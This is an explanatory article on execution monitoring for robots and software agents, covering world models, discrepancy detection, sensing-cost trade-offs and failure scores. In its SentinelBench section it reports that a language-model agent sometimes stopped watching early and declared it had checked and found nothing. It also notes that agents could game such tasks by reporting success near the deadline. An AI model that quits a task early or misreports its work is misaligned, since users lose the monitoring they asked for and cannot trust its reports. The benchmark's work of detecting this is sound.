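# Execution monitoring for autonomous agents

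## What execution monitoring is and what a monitor consists of

In execution monitoring, an autonomous agent carrying out a plan checks that the world is developing as the plan requires and acts to correct any deviation. The agent may be a robot, a spacecraft controller or a program that operates a computer. It chooses its actions using a model of the world, which may be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

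Without such a check, a robot can carry on with a task after a step has failed. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects failures of simulated robot arms controlled by six policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In one recording, the robot has to move a black bowl to a plate. It misses the bowl, then moves its empty gripper along the usual path toward the plate. A robot that drives to a table to fetch a box fails in much the same way if someone takes the box before it arrives. It reaches the table correctly but can't carry out the rest of its plan without the box.

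Later work builds on the definition of execution monitoring in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998), in which the robot observes the world for discrepancies from its internal representation and recovers from those it finds. The internal representation is the agent's world model, which records the current state and each action's preconditions (what must hold before the action can work) and effects (what the action makes true or false). A discrepancy is a difference between what the model predicts and what the agent observes.

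Other researchers define execution monitoring differently. Bjäreland (2001) compared several definitions in *Model-Based Execution Monitoring*. Dean and Wellman counted any sensing that influences a robot's later actions, which is broad enough to include most feedback control. Saffiotti rejected the comparison with an expected course and wanted the monitor to identify the situations for which the plan's information is relevant. Bjäreland kept the 1998 definition and added a step in which the agent classifies each discrepancy. *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of the field by Fritz (2005), focuses on whether the plan still holds. The monitor verifies that the plan is still valid and still the best one, and the agent replans if it is not. Under this definition, a robot that notices a moved chair in a room it will never enter again can carry on, because the discrepancy is not relevant to its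 plan.

Execution monitoring is about as old as the mobile robot. Munson's *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (1971) argued that a robot must monitor the success of its plans if its software cannot fully model its surroundings. A year later, researchers at the same institute, SRI, described how their robot Shakey pushed boxes between rooms under the control of PLANEX, a program that checked which part of the plan still applied. By the end of the 1990s, NASA's Deep Space One probe carried a monitoring system named Livingstone. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes dozens of current robot systems that check an action before, during or after it runs, often with a language model or a vision-language model. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes some agents that operate a computer through its screen and compare each new screenshot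 with the effects they expected. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that language-model agents seldom act on evidence of their own errors.

### Where discrepancies come from

The missed bowl is a failed action because the robot did what it intended but the effect did not follow. The missing box is the result of an exogenous event, a change that the agent did not cause. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how such events affect performance by testing fourteen robot policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks. Both runs in a pair had the same starting state and the same actions up to a certain moment, when the simulator altered one of them by moving the target, shifting the camera, adding an obstacle or making one of several other changes. Every policy did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points.

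Sensors also make errors. In the same experiments, the success rate of a policy named Fast-WAM fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when sensor noise began, although the noise did not move any objects.

The model itself can also be wrong. Fritz describes a soccer robot whose kicking device blows a fuse during a game. With the ball in front of the goal, the robot triggers a kick, detects that the ball is still at its feet, and replans. Because its model still includes the assumption that kicking works, the best plan is to kick again, and the robot repeats this until the chance has gone, although pushing the ball into the goal would have worked. A model can also be right at the start and go out of date, as *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) describes for language-model agents on long tasks. Fritz adds a subtler case, in which the goal changes and the plan no longer serves it, even if every prediction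 about the world comes true.

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that even a more careful designer could not prevent all this by writing a better model, because of what is called the "qualification problem". In *Circumscription*, McCarthy wrote that successfully using a rowboat to cross a river requires the oars and rowlocks to be present, unbroken and of matching size. A designer can add many more conditions, until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. People get around this by assuming that a tool will work unless they know of something that prevents it. A planner must make the same kind of assumption to plan at all, and it will sometimes be wrong.

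This is also why De Giacomo and colleagues wanted a separate monitor. In their view, a robot that meets a discrepancy can give up, ask its programmer for a program that anticipates every possible discrepancy, or draw on a stock of general recovery methods. They chose the last because they believed programmers would find it difficult to foresee all the exceptional cases.

### The monitoring loop

Fritz divides execution monitoring into components that pass information to one another. The robot that has come to fetch the box can illustrate them.

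The *model*, which the robot also used for planning, predicts that the camera will show a box on the table. *Observations* arrive at a fixed rate or when the robot requests them, and typically reveal only part of the state. In this example, the camera shows an empty table.

*Diagnosis* estimates the actual state and the events that led to it. Someone may have taken the box, it may have fallen behind the table, or the robot may have stopped at the wrong table. These explanations all fit the same image but require different actions, so the robot may need to look around before it does anything else.

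*State evaluation* determines whether the current plan is still valid, and still the best, in the estimated state. If the box is gone, the precondition of the next action (grasp the box) fails. If the box is only two centimeters to the left of its expected place, a competent gripper can still grasp it, and the plan remains valid. Fritz considered state evaluation crucial and found that researchers had given it very little attention. He attributes this to the artificial domains of the planning literature, where a designer models only the features that matter to the problem, so virtually any discrepancy affects the plan. In a real environment, measured quantities nearly always differ a little from their predicted values, and most exogenous events have nothing to do with the task. The designer cannot leave these details out of the model, because some of them matter in some situations.

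The robot then *continues or replans*. When it replans, it can change part of the existing plan (plan repair) or make a new plan from the current state.

Fritz developed this scheme from Bjäreland's, which has five functions. Each answers a question, and the table sets them beside Fritz's components.

| Question | Function in Bjäreland | Component in Fritz |
|---|---|---|
| What state is the system in now? | Situation assessment | Observations |
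| What state should it be in? | Expectation assessment | Model |
| Did something go otherwise than expected? | Discrepancy detection | Diagnosis |
| What went wrong? | Discrepancy classification | Diagnosis |
| Does the plan still hold? | None | State evaluation |
| How does execution go on? | Recovery | Replanning |

In Bjäreland's scheme, the monitor computes an expected state and an actual state, compares them, and looks for the cause of any discrepancy. Fritz objects that an agent does not always need to know the exact discrepancy, and that a probabilistic model may not have a single expected state to compare with. He also prefers the word "replanning" to "recovery" because some surprises are lucky. For example, if a colleague has already carried a box to its destination, the robot assigned to move it has nothing to recover from but should still change its plan.

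The older scheme mostly lacks an evaluation step. Bjäreland wrote that some discrepancies require no action, and he sorted discrepancies into benign and malignant ones, but that sorting mainly determines what to do about the model. The agent recovers from a benign discrepancy with the model it has, while a malignant one also requires it to correct the model, as the soccer robot needed to. The sorting doesn't determine whether the remaining steps of the plan would still succeed.

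Explicit expectations are still in use. In the robot planning system of *EMPIRIC* (2026), the agent annotates each skill in its plan with the outcomes it expects and checks them after the skill has run. Because the agent is uncertain about the state, it samples possible states from its current belief and treats an expectation as unmet if it holds in fewer than half of them. When an expectation is unmet, the sequence of skills stops by default, and the agent may revise the plan, gather more information, update its estimates or edit the model. For example, if it expects two glued blocks to rise together and they separate, its model of the glue is wrong.

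### Executing blind and sensing after every action

In open-loop execution, an agent works through its plan without any sensor reading influencing what it does. This is quick and takes little computation, and it is reasonable where the effects of actions are close to certain. Most current robot policies run open-loop for short stretches. Those that Liu and colleagues tested issue eight movements at a time, at a rate of 20 per second, so the arm moves for 0.4 seconds based on a single observation. As the researchers increased the batch size from 4 movements to 32, the robots recovered from failures less and less often.

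At the opposite extreme, the agent senses after every action, as the 1998 monitor does. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) describes a common version in which the robot updates its state after each action and replans if the observation is unexpected. The planner can then be simple, since it can assume that every action will succeed and rely on replanning when one doesn't. However, such a planner never weighs an action's possible outcomes against each other and has no reason to include actions that gather information.

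Observing more often does not guarantee success either. Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions the robot executed between observations, and the mid-task event lowered the success rate at every setting they tried. In most cases the policies received an image of the changed scene, but many still failed.

### Acting under uncertainty: MDPs and POMDPs

Researchers often describe these trade-offs using a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it does not know in advance how an action will turn out.

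The bowl task serves as a small example, with invented numbers. During the task, the robot is in one of two states, "holding" or "empty", and has two actions, grasp and carry. A grasp succeeds with probability 0.8. It begins by opening the gripper, so grasping again drops anything the robot already holds. Carrying ends the task, and the robot earns 10 points if the bowl arrives. It loses 1 point for each action. A robot that grasps once and carries without looking earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 points. In the MDP, the robot sees the result of each grasp and repeats it until it holds the bowl. This takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 grasps, so the robot earns an average of 10 − 1.25 − 1 = 7.75 points.

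In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly. It receives observations, which may be wrong, and keeps a belief state, which gives a probability for each state it might be in. Suppose the gripper has a sensor that is right 90% of the time, and the probability of "holding" after one grasp is 0.8 before any reading. A reading of "empty" lowers that probability to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, so nearly a third of "empty" readings are false alarms. A reading of "holding" raises it to 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97. The best rule is still to grasp again after "empty" and carry after "holding". It earns about 7.4 points on average, which in this example keeps most of the benefit of checking with a perfect sensor.

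The solution of an MDP is a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every state. Fritz points out that an agent with such a policy needs no separate monitor for surprises, because it already has an action for any state it reaches, though in a POMDP it must still estimate the state. But the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no feature of the world, so thirty features give more than a billion states, and the policy becomes invalid when the goal changes. In practice, agents tend to plan for the events they expect and deal with others as they come up, which is why they need monitors.

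Language-model agents usually have no belief state either. They keep a growing text log of their actions and observations, and *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that they lack a summary of that history to use in deciding the next step.

### What changes the design of a monitor

Fritz reports that in 1986 Doyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for deciding which facts a robot should monitor: how uncertain a fact is, whether later actions depend on it, how important it is, and how easily the robot could recover if it turned out to be false. These criteria overlap with the features of the task and agent that shape a monitor today.

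The payoff of the task matters because a check is worth making only if its result could improve what the agent does. An agent may be right to keep a second-best plan when the gain from replanning would not justify the effort. Noise matters because a monitor that reacts to every small difference will interrupt plans that were going well. In Bjäreland's example, a gust of wind pushes a drone off its predicted path. The system should be able to correct deviations within certain bounds by itself, but a large jump deserves more serious treatment.

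An agent can check for mistakes after acting if it can undo them. It has to check before taking a fatal action, which is one whose bad outcome would end the task or the agent. Limits on reasoning also matter, because the world keeps changing while the agent thinks, and a correct diagnosis may come too late to be useful.

Observations seldom reveal the whole state, and each one uses time, energy, money or computation. In the MDP version of the bowl task, the robot looked without penalty. If each look carried a penalty of more than 1.4 points, the robot would do better to carry the bowl without looking.

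## How often to observe when looking has a cost

When each observation has a sensing cost, an agent needs a monitoring strategy, a rule for when to observe and what to observe. In the bowl task, a single break-even sensing cost determined whether the robot should look at all. On a longer task, the agent must also choose how long to wait between observations, so that it detects changes in time without wasting resources by looking too often.

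How often an agent should observe depends largely on what it knows about when the event will happen. Cohen, Lesser and Hart sorted everyday cases this way in *Intelligent, Real-time Problem Solving*. Someone who knows that cupcakes need exactly 30 minutes and has an accurate timer never has to look into the oven. Someone waiting for a train can sit in the station restaurant and rely on the whistle, if it sounds early enough to leave time to reach the platform. The agent has to look when the time of the event is uncertain and nothing announces it.

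### Periodic monitoring

In periodic monitoring, the agent observes at a fixed interval, whatever the last observation showed. Cohen and colleagues studied it in Phoenix, their simulator of forest firefighting, where a helicopter has to look for new fires. Suppose each flight costs H, a fire starts in any given hour with a small probability p, and a fire does damage of F per hour until the helicopter finds it.

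If a helicopter flies every T hours and each flight costs H, the flights cost H/T per hour. On average, a fire burns for T/2 hours before the next flight. If a fire starts with probability p each hour and costs F for every hour it burns, fires cost pFT/2 per hour. A longer interval lowers the cost of flights and raises the cost of fires. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, at T = √(2H/(Fp)). With invented figures of 100 for a flight, 50 per hour for a fire and a probability of 0.01, the helicopter should fly every 20 hours. If fires became four times as frequent, the best interval would halve.

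The group proved that periodic monitoring is optimal when the agent knows nothing about the timing except this probability. The formula also assumes that damage grows at a steady rate, so the right interval would be different for an infection, which spreads faster the longer it goes unnoticed.

People do not seem to find the best interval. Fatima, a student in the group, had 30 volunteers do a monitoring task of this kind, and their average costs were higher than those of 30 runs of a statistical learning program. Fatima then programmed two of the strategies that volunteers said they had used. These programs did better than the volunteers but fell short of the optimum.

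### The cupcake problem

An agent often has a rough idea of when something will happen. In the standard example, the psychologists Ceci and Bronfenbrenner (1985) asked children aged 10 and 14 to take cupcakes out of an oven at a set time. The children could play Pac-Man while they waited, but the clock was on the wall behind them, so they had to stop playing to look at it, and the experimenters could count the looks.

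As Cohen and colleagues recount the study, the children checked the clock often at first, then seldom, then often again as the time approached. Ceci and Bronfenbrenner explained the frequent early checks as calibration, in which the children matched their own sense of time to the clock. Atkin and Cohen (1993), in *Genetic Programming to Learn an Agent's Monitoring Strategy*, report that the 14-year-olds shortened their intervals as the deadline neared, while the 10-year-olds checked at regular intervals. They suggest that the younger children may have had a less accurate internal clock or may not yet have developed the better strategy.

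Later psychological research also suggests that the last few checks matter. *A naturalistic virtual reality task reveals difficulties in time-based prospective memory* (2025) reviews experiments in which children had to do something at a set time. In one, the number of clock checks in the last interval before that time predicted success in children with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *The Effect of Time Monitoring on the Development of Time-Based Prospective Memory* (2024) compared children aged 7 to 11. The younger children could improve only by checking more often, while the older ones made better use of their checks.

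Eric Hansen, another student in Cohen's group, treated the child's sense of time as a world model and the wall clock as the world. Looking at the clock corrects the child's estimate of the time, which then drifts until the next look. A three-minute error is harmless when 25 minutes remain but burns the cupcakes when only two remain.

### Interval reduction and the number of looks

The 14-year-olds' strategy is a form of interval reduction, in which the agent waits for a fixed fraction of the estimated remaining time and then looks again. Atkin and Cohen call the spatial version proportional reduction. A robot estimates the distance to its goal, moves a fixed fraction k of that distance, and takes a new reading.

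The number of looks follows from simple algebra. If the readings are accurate, each move leaves a share 1 − k of the distance, so after n moves from a starting distance D the robot is D(1 − k)ⁿ from the goal. It may stop once this is no more than some stopping distance e. Solving D(1 − k)ⁿ = e for n gives

n = ln(D/e) ÷ (−ln(1 − k)),

rounded up to a whole number. The robot also looks once before it first moves, so it makes n + 1 looks in all.

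Atkin and Cohen use the example of a robot that starts 32 units from its goal with k = 0.5. It looks at the start and again after moves of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 units, which makes six looks and leaves it 1 unit from the goal. A periodic robot that looks every 5 units also makes six looks. From 64 units, interval reduction needs seven looks and the periodic robot needs twelve. From 1,024 units, interval reduction needs 11 and the periodic robot needs 204.

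This comparison favors the periodic robot, which may still be several units from the goal at its last look. To stop within 1 unit without touching the obstacle, a robot that moves only in fixed steps must keep them to 1 unit or less. It then needs 32 looks from the shorter distance and 64 from the longer. With interval reduction, the robot takes long steps until precision matters.

### The chance of going too far

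If the sensor were perfect, the robot could look once and drive the whole distance. Because a reading that is too high can send it into the obstacle, it drives only a fraction of the measured distance before looking again. Atkin and Cohen state that under this strategy, called proportional reduction, the probability of overshooting is the same after every look. Whether this is true depends on how the sensor's error changes with distance.

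Suppose that the true distance is d and that the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of m × d, so that a reading from twice as far away is typically wrong by twice as much. The robot reads a distance r and moves kr. It hits the obstacle if kr is greater than d, which means that the reading was too high by more than d/k − d, or d(1 − k)/k. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this margin into

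(1 − k) ÷ (km) standard deviations.

The distance d cancels out, so the chance of a collision is the same at every step. For k = 0.5 and m = 0.5, the margin is 2 standard deviations and the chance is about 2.3% per move, or 11% over five moves. Reducing k to 0.4 widens the margin to 3 standard deviations and lowers the chance to about 0.13% per move. The robot then needs about seven moves to get from 32 units to 1, but the two extra looks cut the total risk by about nine-tenths, to around 1%. The same expression shows why a robot with a noisier sensor should move a smaller fraction each time.

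However, the 1993 paper describes the variance of the sonar's noise, not its standard deviation, as proportional to the distance. Taken literally, this makes the standard deviation √(md) and the margin ((1 − k)/k) × √(d/m), which shrinks as the robot approaches. With k = 0.5 and m = 1, the chance of a collision is about 0.003% on a move that starts 16 units away, 2.3% from 4 units and 16% from 1 unit. To keep the risk constant, the robot would have to move a smaller fraction of the distance as it got closer.

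Both kinds of error occur in practice. A clock that runs 10% fast accumulates an error proportional to the elapsed time. If its ticks instead vary randomly and independently around the correct length, the variance of the error is proportional to the elapsed time. A designer who wants to use a constant fraction has to find out which kind of error the sensor makes.

### Evolving monitoring strategies

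Atkin and Cohen used genetic programming to find out whether interval reduction would emerge without anyone programming it. Genetic programming improves a population of programs by repeated selection, mutation and recombination. Each program controlled a simulated robot that had to get as close as possible to an obstacle without touching it. Moving, turning and using the sonar consumed energy, and hitting the obstacle carried a heavy penalty.

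Each run began with 800 random programs of 30 commands each. The algorithm scored every program on 12 pairs of starting points and goals, rewarding closeness to the goal and subtracting the energy used. It copied the best tenth unchanged into the next generation. To fill the rest, it repeatedly drew two programs at random and kept the better one, then altered or recombined some of those it had kept. Most runs settled within 300 to 800 generations.

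The researchers tested five levels of sensor noise and three ranges of starting distance. For each of the 15 combinations, they did 10 runs with different random seeds, kept the best program, and tested it on 36 new pairs. The table gives the strategy of each of these programs.

| Sensor noise (m) | Start 1 to 4 units away | Start 5 to 10 units away | Start 12 to 18 units away |
|---|---|---|---|
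| 0 | Proportion of the squared distance | Proportion of the squared distance | Fraction plus a fixed step |
| 0.5 | Fraction of 0.7 | Fraction plus a fixed step | Fraction of 0.7 |
| 1.0 | Proportion of the squared distance, passing to one side | Fraction of 0.4 | Fraction plus a fixed step, passing to one side |
| 2.0 | Fraction of 0.5 | No looking, passing to one side | Fraction plus a fixed step |
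| 3.0 | Check for the obstacle's presence, passing to one side | No looking, passing to one side | Fraction plus a fixed step |

Atkin and Cohen expected a robot with a perfect sensor to look only once, but over the two longer ranges it looked several times, and they could not explain why. Over the shortest range, no robot looked more than once at any noise level, apparently because getting a little closer was not worth the energy.

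They had also expected the fraction to fall as noise increased. It fell from 0.7 at a noise level of 0.5 to 0.4 at a level of 1.0, but only a few winners used a pure fraction, so the evidence is weak. Their remaining prediction, that periodic monitoring would become dominant when the readings were nearly useless, was wrong. Periodic programs appeared in several of the noisy settings but scored slightly lower than interval reduction.

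Under heavy noise, some robots did not measure distance. At the highest noise level and the shortest range, the winner moved forward, used the sonar only to check whether anything was ahead, and stopped if so. Otherwise it moved a fixed distance further, curving around the obstacle. In the middle range, at the two highest noise levels, the winner never used the sonar. It aimed to one side of the obstacle and drove about the average distance of its training examples. One of these programs still contained every command needed for interval reduction except the one that used the sonar. Evolved knowledge of typical distances served these robots better than a costly, unreliable reading, though it would have been of little use in an environment with different distances.

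A single winning program per setting is weak evidence of the optimal strategy. In a typical setting, the best scores from repeated runs ranged from 1502 to 1598, compared with about 1000 for a program that did nothing. The researchers found it hard to tell a useful new strategy from a poor one that had survived. They suspected, for example, that the fixed step was a leftover that did too little harm for selection to remove.

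In *Monitoring in Embedded Agents*, Atkin and Cohen (1995) later showed, both mathematically and in simulation, that interval reduction outperforms periodic monitoring on a wide class of cupcake problems. In *Monitoring strategies for embedded agents* (1996), they reported finding only a few general strategies, chiefly these two, and speculated that there are no others.

### Letting the state set the interval

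Interval reduction is only an approximation. Hansen solved the cupcake problem exactly with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the deadline. The value of waiting 10 minutes before the next look depends on what the agent would do with the time left afterwards, so the method solves the short remaining times first and uses those results to solve the longer ones. As with interval reduction, the agent looks more often near the deadline. But the best waiting time is not a constant fraction of the time left, and at some points another look is not worth making. Interval reduction also has no way to set k from the costs of looking and of being late.

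The same method applies to tasks without a deadline. Hansen and Cohen (1993), in *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty*, pointed out that an ordinary MDP lets the agent observe the state at every time step without penalty. They paired each action with a number of steps to wait before the next observation. Multiplying the single-step transition probabilities gives the probability of each outcome of such a pair.

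Their example can describe a machine that wears out. The machine has five conditions, numbered 0 to 4. At each step it may stay in its condition or drift to a neighboring one, but once it reaches condition 4 it stays there until it is restarted. Each step in condition 4 costs 2 points, restarting the machine at condition 0 costs 3, and looking at its condition costs 1. Future costs count for 5% less with each step.

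Starting from condition 0, an agent that looks at every step has an expected total cost of 21.06 points, 20 of them from looking. When the agent chooses its own intervals, the total falls to 4.98. It waits 11, 8, 5 and 2 steps after seeing conditions 0, 1, 2 and 3, respectively. The intervals get shorter as the agent nears the costly condition, much as the 14-year-olds' did as the deadline approached, although no one told the agent to shorten them.

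The expected cost is slightly higher from condition 3 (8.44 points) than from condition 4 (7.98 points). An agent that sees the machine in condition 4 can restart it immediately. A restart has no effect in condition 3, so the agent has to wait, risk some steps in the costly condition, and incur the cost of another look to find out whether the machine has entered it.

*Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* (Hansen, 1994) describes a planner that decides how often an agent should sense. Hansen argued that when sensing has a cost, the best strategy probably lies between sensing after every action and never sensing. Most earlier work on plan execution had assumed one or the other. The planner sets the interval from the current state and the sensing cost, so the agent senses more often when it needs to. It is also an "anytime" planner, which means it can return a usable plan if interrupted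 and a better one if it has more time.

An agent may want to take several different actions between observations, such as three steps forward and a turn. This makes planning difficult because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the interval. If the agent performs one action and then waits, as with the machine, the number of options grows only in proportion to the interval.

### Choosing at each step whether to look

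In a more recent model, from Kapoor and Nair's *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost* (2025), the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to observe the resulting state at a fixed cost. If it doesn't observe the state, it must choose its next action knowing only the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since, from which it can calculate its belief state. This is a special kind of POMDP in which one observation removes all uncertainty about the current state.

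Kapoor and Nair derived a threshold for the cost of looking, below which always looking is optimal. If the agent skips a look, it has to commit to a next action that will not be the best one in some of the states it might be in, so skipping has an expected loss. The threshold is the smallest such loss over all starting states and all pairs of actions, discounted by one step. If a single action would be best in every state that could result, a look could not change what the agent does next, so the threshold is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee for any positive cost.

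In an example with two states and two actions, this threshold is 0.05, so the agent should always look when the observation cost is 0.01. At a cost of 0.25, the best policy stopped changing once the agent was allowed to take two actions in a row without looking, and a calculation that allowed four proved that longer runs without looking would not help.

Such calculations become impractical in larger problems. With four actions, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 blind actions. Kapoor and Nair therefore wrote a faster algorithm, Selective Policy Improvement (SPI), which starts from the policy of always looking. For each state, it compares looking after the next action with waiting to look until after the second. It keeps adding blind actions as long as each one lowers the expected cost.

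One test of SPI used a model of intensive care for sepsis built from hospital records, with 716 patient states and 25 treatments. SPI earned 1 point if the simulated patient survived and lost between 0.005 and 0.1 points each time it looked at the patient's state. At the lowest penalty, SPI scored 0.765, compared with 0.741 for SARSOP, a general POMDP solver, and 0.740 for an earlier method designed for the same kind of problem. In a simulated taxi task, SPI's advantage was larger when the penalty for looking was high. At a penalty of 5 points per look, SPI averaged −9.8 points and the other two about −20.

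SPI does not always find the best policy. In one small grid world, it scored 20.99 with an observation cost of 0.01 and 23.08 with a cost of 0.05. Lowering this cost can't lower the optimal score, because the agent could keep the same policy, so 20.99 must be below the optimum. Another solver reached 23.08 at a cost of 0.01.

*Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* applies similar reasoning to a plan's preconditions. The value of a report on a precondition depends on how likely the report is to change the plan and how well the agent could do without the report. To calculate this value, the agent needs the probability that the precondition fails, the loss from attempting the action anyway, and the value of the best alternative plan.

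### Agents that wait for events on the web

Language-model agents face the cupcake problem when a user asks them to watch for an email or a change in a share price. Each look at the screen requires a call to the model, which costs money and adds to the text the model has to process at the next call. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such agents wait. The benchmark has 100 tasks in ten imitation web applications, including an email client, a calendar and a stock-trading site, where events happen on a schedule whatever the agent does. In one task, the agent has to watch a list of job advertisements and apply if a new one mentions Kubernetes.

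The researchers tested three models that are no longer the newest: GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a local computer. Each model was tested in two versions of the same browser agent, which differed only in how they could wait.

In one version, the agent had a tool named *sleep*, which paused it for a number of seconds set by the model. In the other, it had *wait_for*, and the model supplied a description of the event and a maximum waiting time. This tool copied the page's text once per second and compared it with the text at the start. It called the model only when something new had appeared, to judge whether the change was the expected event. This took less compute than calling the model every second. The tool worked somewhat like the train whistle, except that the agent had to describe the event in advance.

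With GPT-5.4, *wait_for* was cheaper and more successful overall. The table compares the two versions on the standard tasks, which last up to 10 minutes, and on the same tasks stretched to 40 minutes.

| GPT-5.4 | *wait_for*, 10 min | *sleep*, 10 min | *wait_for*, 40 min | *sleep*, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, of 100 | 75 | 68 | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
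| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 42.3 s | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

When the tasks became four times as long, the median cost with *sleep* rose about fourfold, as one would expect if the agent looks at a steady rate. With *wait_for*, it roughly doubled. The most expensive task cost $31.15 with *sleep* and $10.59 with *wait_for*.

The model could have slept for longer. According to the logs, agents with this tool slept for 5 to 10 seconds at a time or not at all. The helicopter's trade-off gives a rough idea of how wasteful this is. The median cost was $1.17 for about 20 tool calls, or around 6 cents per look. If the event comes after five minutes on average, looking every 10 seconds is the best choice only if each minute of delay costs the user about $20. Few people would pay that much to learn a minute sooner that a post has reached 100 likes.

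The weaker models gained less accuracy from *wait_for*. GPT-4o passed 48 tasks with *wait_for* and 46 with *sleep*, while Qwen passed 48 with *wait_for* and 49 with *sleep*. Their median costs still fell by about half, and both reacted about twice as fast.

All three models did slightly worse with *wait_for* on tasks that require the agent to act in order to see anything, for example by opening each conversation to check for an attachment. GPT-5.4 passed 50% of these tasks with the tool and 60% without it, probably because the tool watches one page while the evidence is on another. Maldaner and colleagues' conclusion that using *wait_for* has little downside holds mainly for tasks where the event shows on the page that the tool is watching.

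In 20 of the 100 tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still working or watching at the end. The researchers included these tasks because an agent could otherwise pass many tasks by reporting success just before time ran out. GPT-5.4 passed 19 of the 20 with *wait_for* but only 14 with *sleep*. In some of the failures, it read the page correctly but ended the task with a message that it had checked and not found the event. It had treated a request to keep watching as a request to check once.

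The tools probably differ here because *sleep* returns control to the model after every pause, and each time the model has to decide whether to continue. Even a small chance of stopping at each decision adds up over dozens of looks. In the 40-minute runs, most of the failures with *sleep* came from agents that stopped before the event, which fits this explanation. A high score on these 20 tasks is not proof of good monitoring, because an agent that never reported anything would have passed them all. GPT-4o with *sleep* passed all 20, but only 53% of the tasks in which it simply had to notice an event and report it.

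The benchmark schedules its target events at random times within the window, so an agent gains little from learning how often a page usually changes. Its conditions also stay true once they are met. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, the researchers' companion article, notes that the benchmark does not yet include events that call for immediate action, such as buying a share if its price briefly dips below $500. An agent that looks once a minute could miss such a dip.

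## Telling a real discrepancy from noise

Once an agent has looked, it has to decide whether the observation differs from its prediction by more than noise would explain. The gripper sensor in the bowl task gave only two readings, "holding" and "empty", but most sensors return a number, so a designer has to choose which numbers count as a discrepancy.

### Residuals and thresholds

The usual starting point is the residual, which is the observed value minus the predicted value. Suppose the bowl weighs 2 newtons, and the robot's wrist has a force sensor whose noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 newton. After a grasp, the world model predicts a reading of 2 newtons. The residual averages 0 if the robot is holding the bowl and −2 newtons if the gripper is empty.

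A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the residual falls below −1 would raise a false alarm after 16% of good grasps and miss 16% of failed ones. A threshold of −1.5 cuts the false alarms to 7% but increases the missed failures to 31%. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, such as an average of four readings. Averaging four readings halves the standard deviation, and with a threshold of −1 both error rates fall to 2.3%. But the extra readings delay the alarm, and the arm keeps moving while the sensor takes them.

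Small error rates add up over a run. If the monitor makes 100 checks with independent noise, and each has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, about 90% of successful runs will contain at least one. The false-alarm rate is therefore defined per execution, as the share of executions that would have succeeded but on which the monitor raises an alarm. To keep it low, the designer has to know how extreme the residual gets over a whole successful run.

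### Analytical models, learned models and stored knowledge

The survey *Execution Monitoring in Robotics* (Pettersson, 2005) classifies monitors by where their expectations come from, a scheme borrowed from industrial fault detection. Analytical monitors use equations, for example to predict a wheel's speed from its motor voltage. A large residual, the difference between the predicted and measured speeds, suggests that the wheel is stuck. Data-driven monitors learn their expectations from recordings of the robot at work. Knowledge-based monitors use stored knowledge about faults and their symptoms, such as the rule that a gripper is empty if its fingers have closed completely.

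Engineers can write equations for a wheel but can barely do so for a crumpled towel. A rule covers only the faults someone thought of, the difficulty McCarthy described with the rowboat. A learned monitor avoids both problems, but it depends on the robot's later work resembling the recordings it learned from.

### Why one surprise proves little

Even a perfect sensor would not be enough to identify a real discrepancy if the model's predictions are probabilities. In the bowl task, the model predicts that one grasp in five will fail, so a single miss is no evidence that the model is wrong. Six misses in ten attempts would be evidence, because a robot that succeeds 80% of the time would miss at least six times in ten only about 0.6% of the time.

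Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons (2015) built a monitor on this principle in *Plan Execution Monitoring through Detection of Unmet Expectations about Action Outcomes*. It pools the results of many executions and looks for situations where they differ from the model's predictions by a statistically significant amount. It can then suggest a correction to the model for those situations only. The researchers demonstrated it in robot soccer, where the model had to predict how well unfamiliar opponents would intercept passes.

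The monitor has to search through situations because an average can hide a fault. Suppose two-thirds of the bowls are white and the rest are black, and the robot grasps 95% of the white bowls but only half of the black ones. Its overall success rate is the 80% that the model predicts, so no test of that rate would reveal the problem. However, searching many situations also produces false discoveries. A monitor that tests 20 unrelated situations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of raising at least one. It therefore needs stricter evidence for each situation than it would for a single test.

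This approach works for faults that persist over many attempts. A robot about to drop a bowl cannot wait for ten more grasps, so a monitor meant to prevent the drop has to collect its evidence within a single run.

### Failure scores for learned policies

Neural-network policies like the one that missed the bowl are often called vision-language-action models. Such a policy outputs actions without predicting what the camera should show afterwards, so the monitor has no prediction to subtract from the observation. Researchers replace the residual with a failure score, a number computed at each time step that tends to be higher when the run is going wrong. They set a threshold based on how high the score climbs in successful runs. During later runs, the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold.

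The score can be computed from the policy's hidden activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues plotted the activations from many runs and found that those from failing runs clustered together, even when the tasks were different. In one run, the activations moved into this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot. The SAFE detector is a small network trained to turn the activations from the policy's last layer into a score, which it does in less than a millisecond per step.

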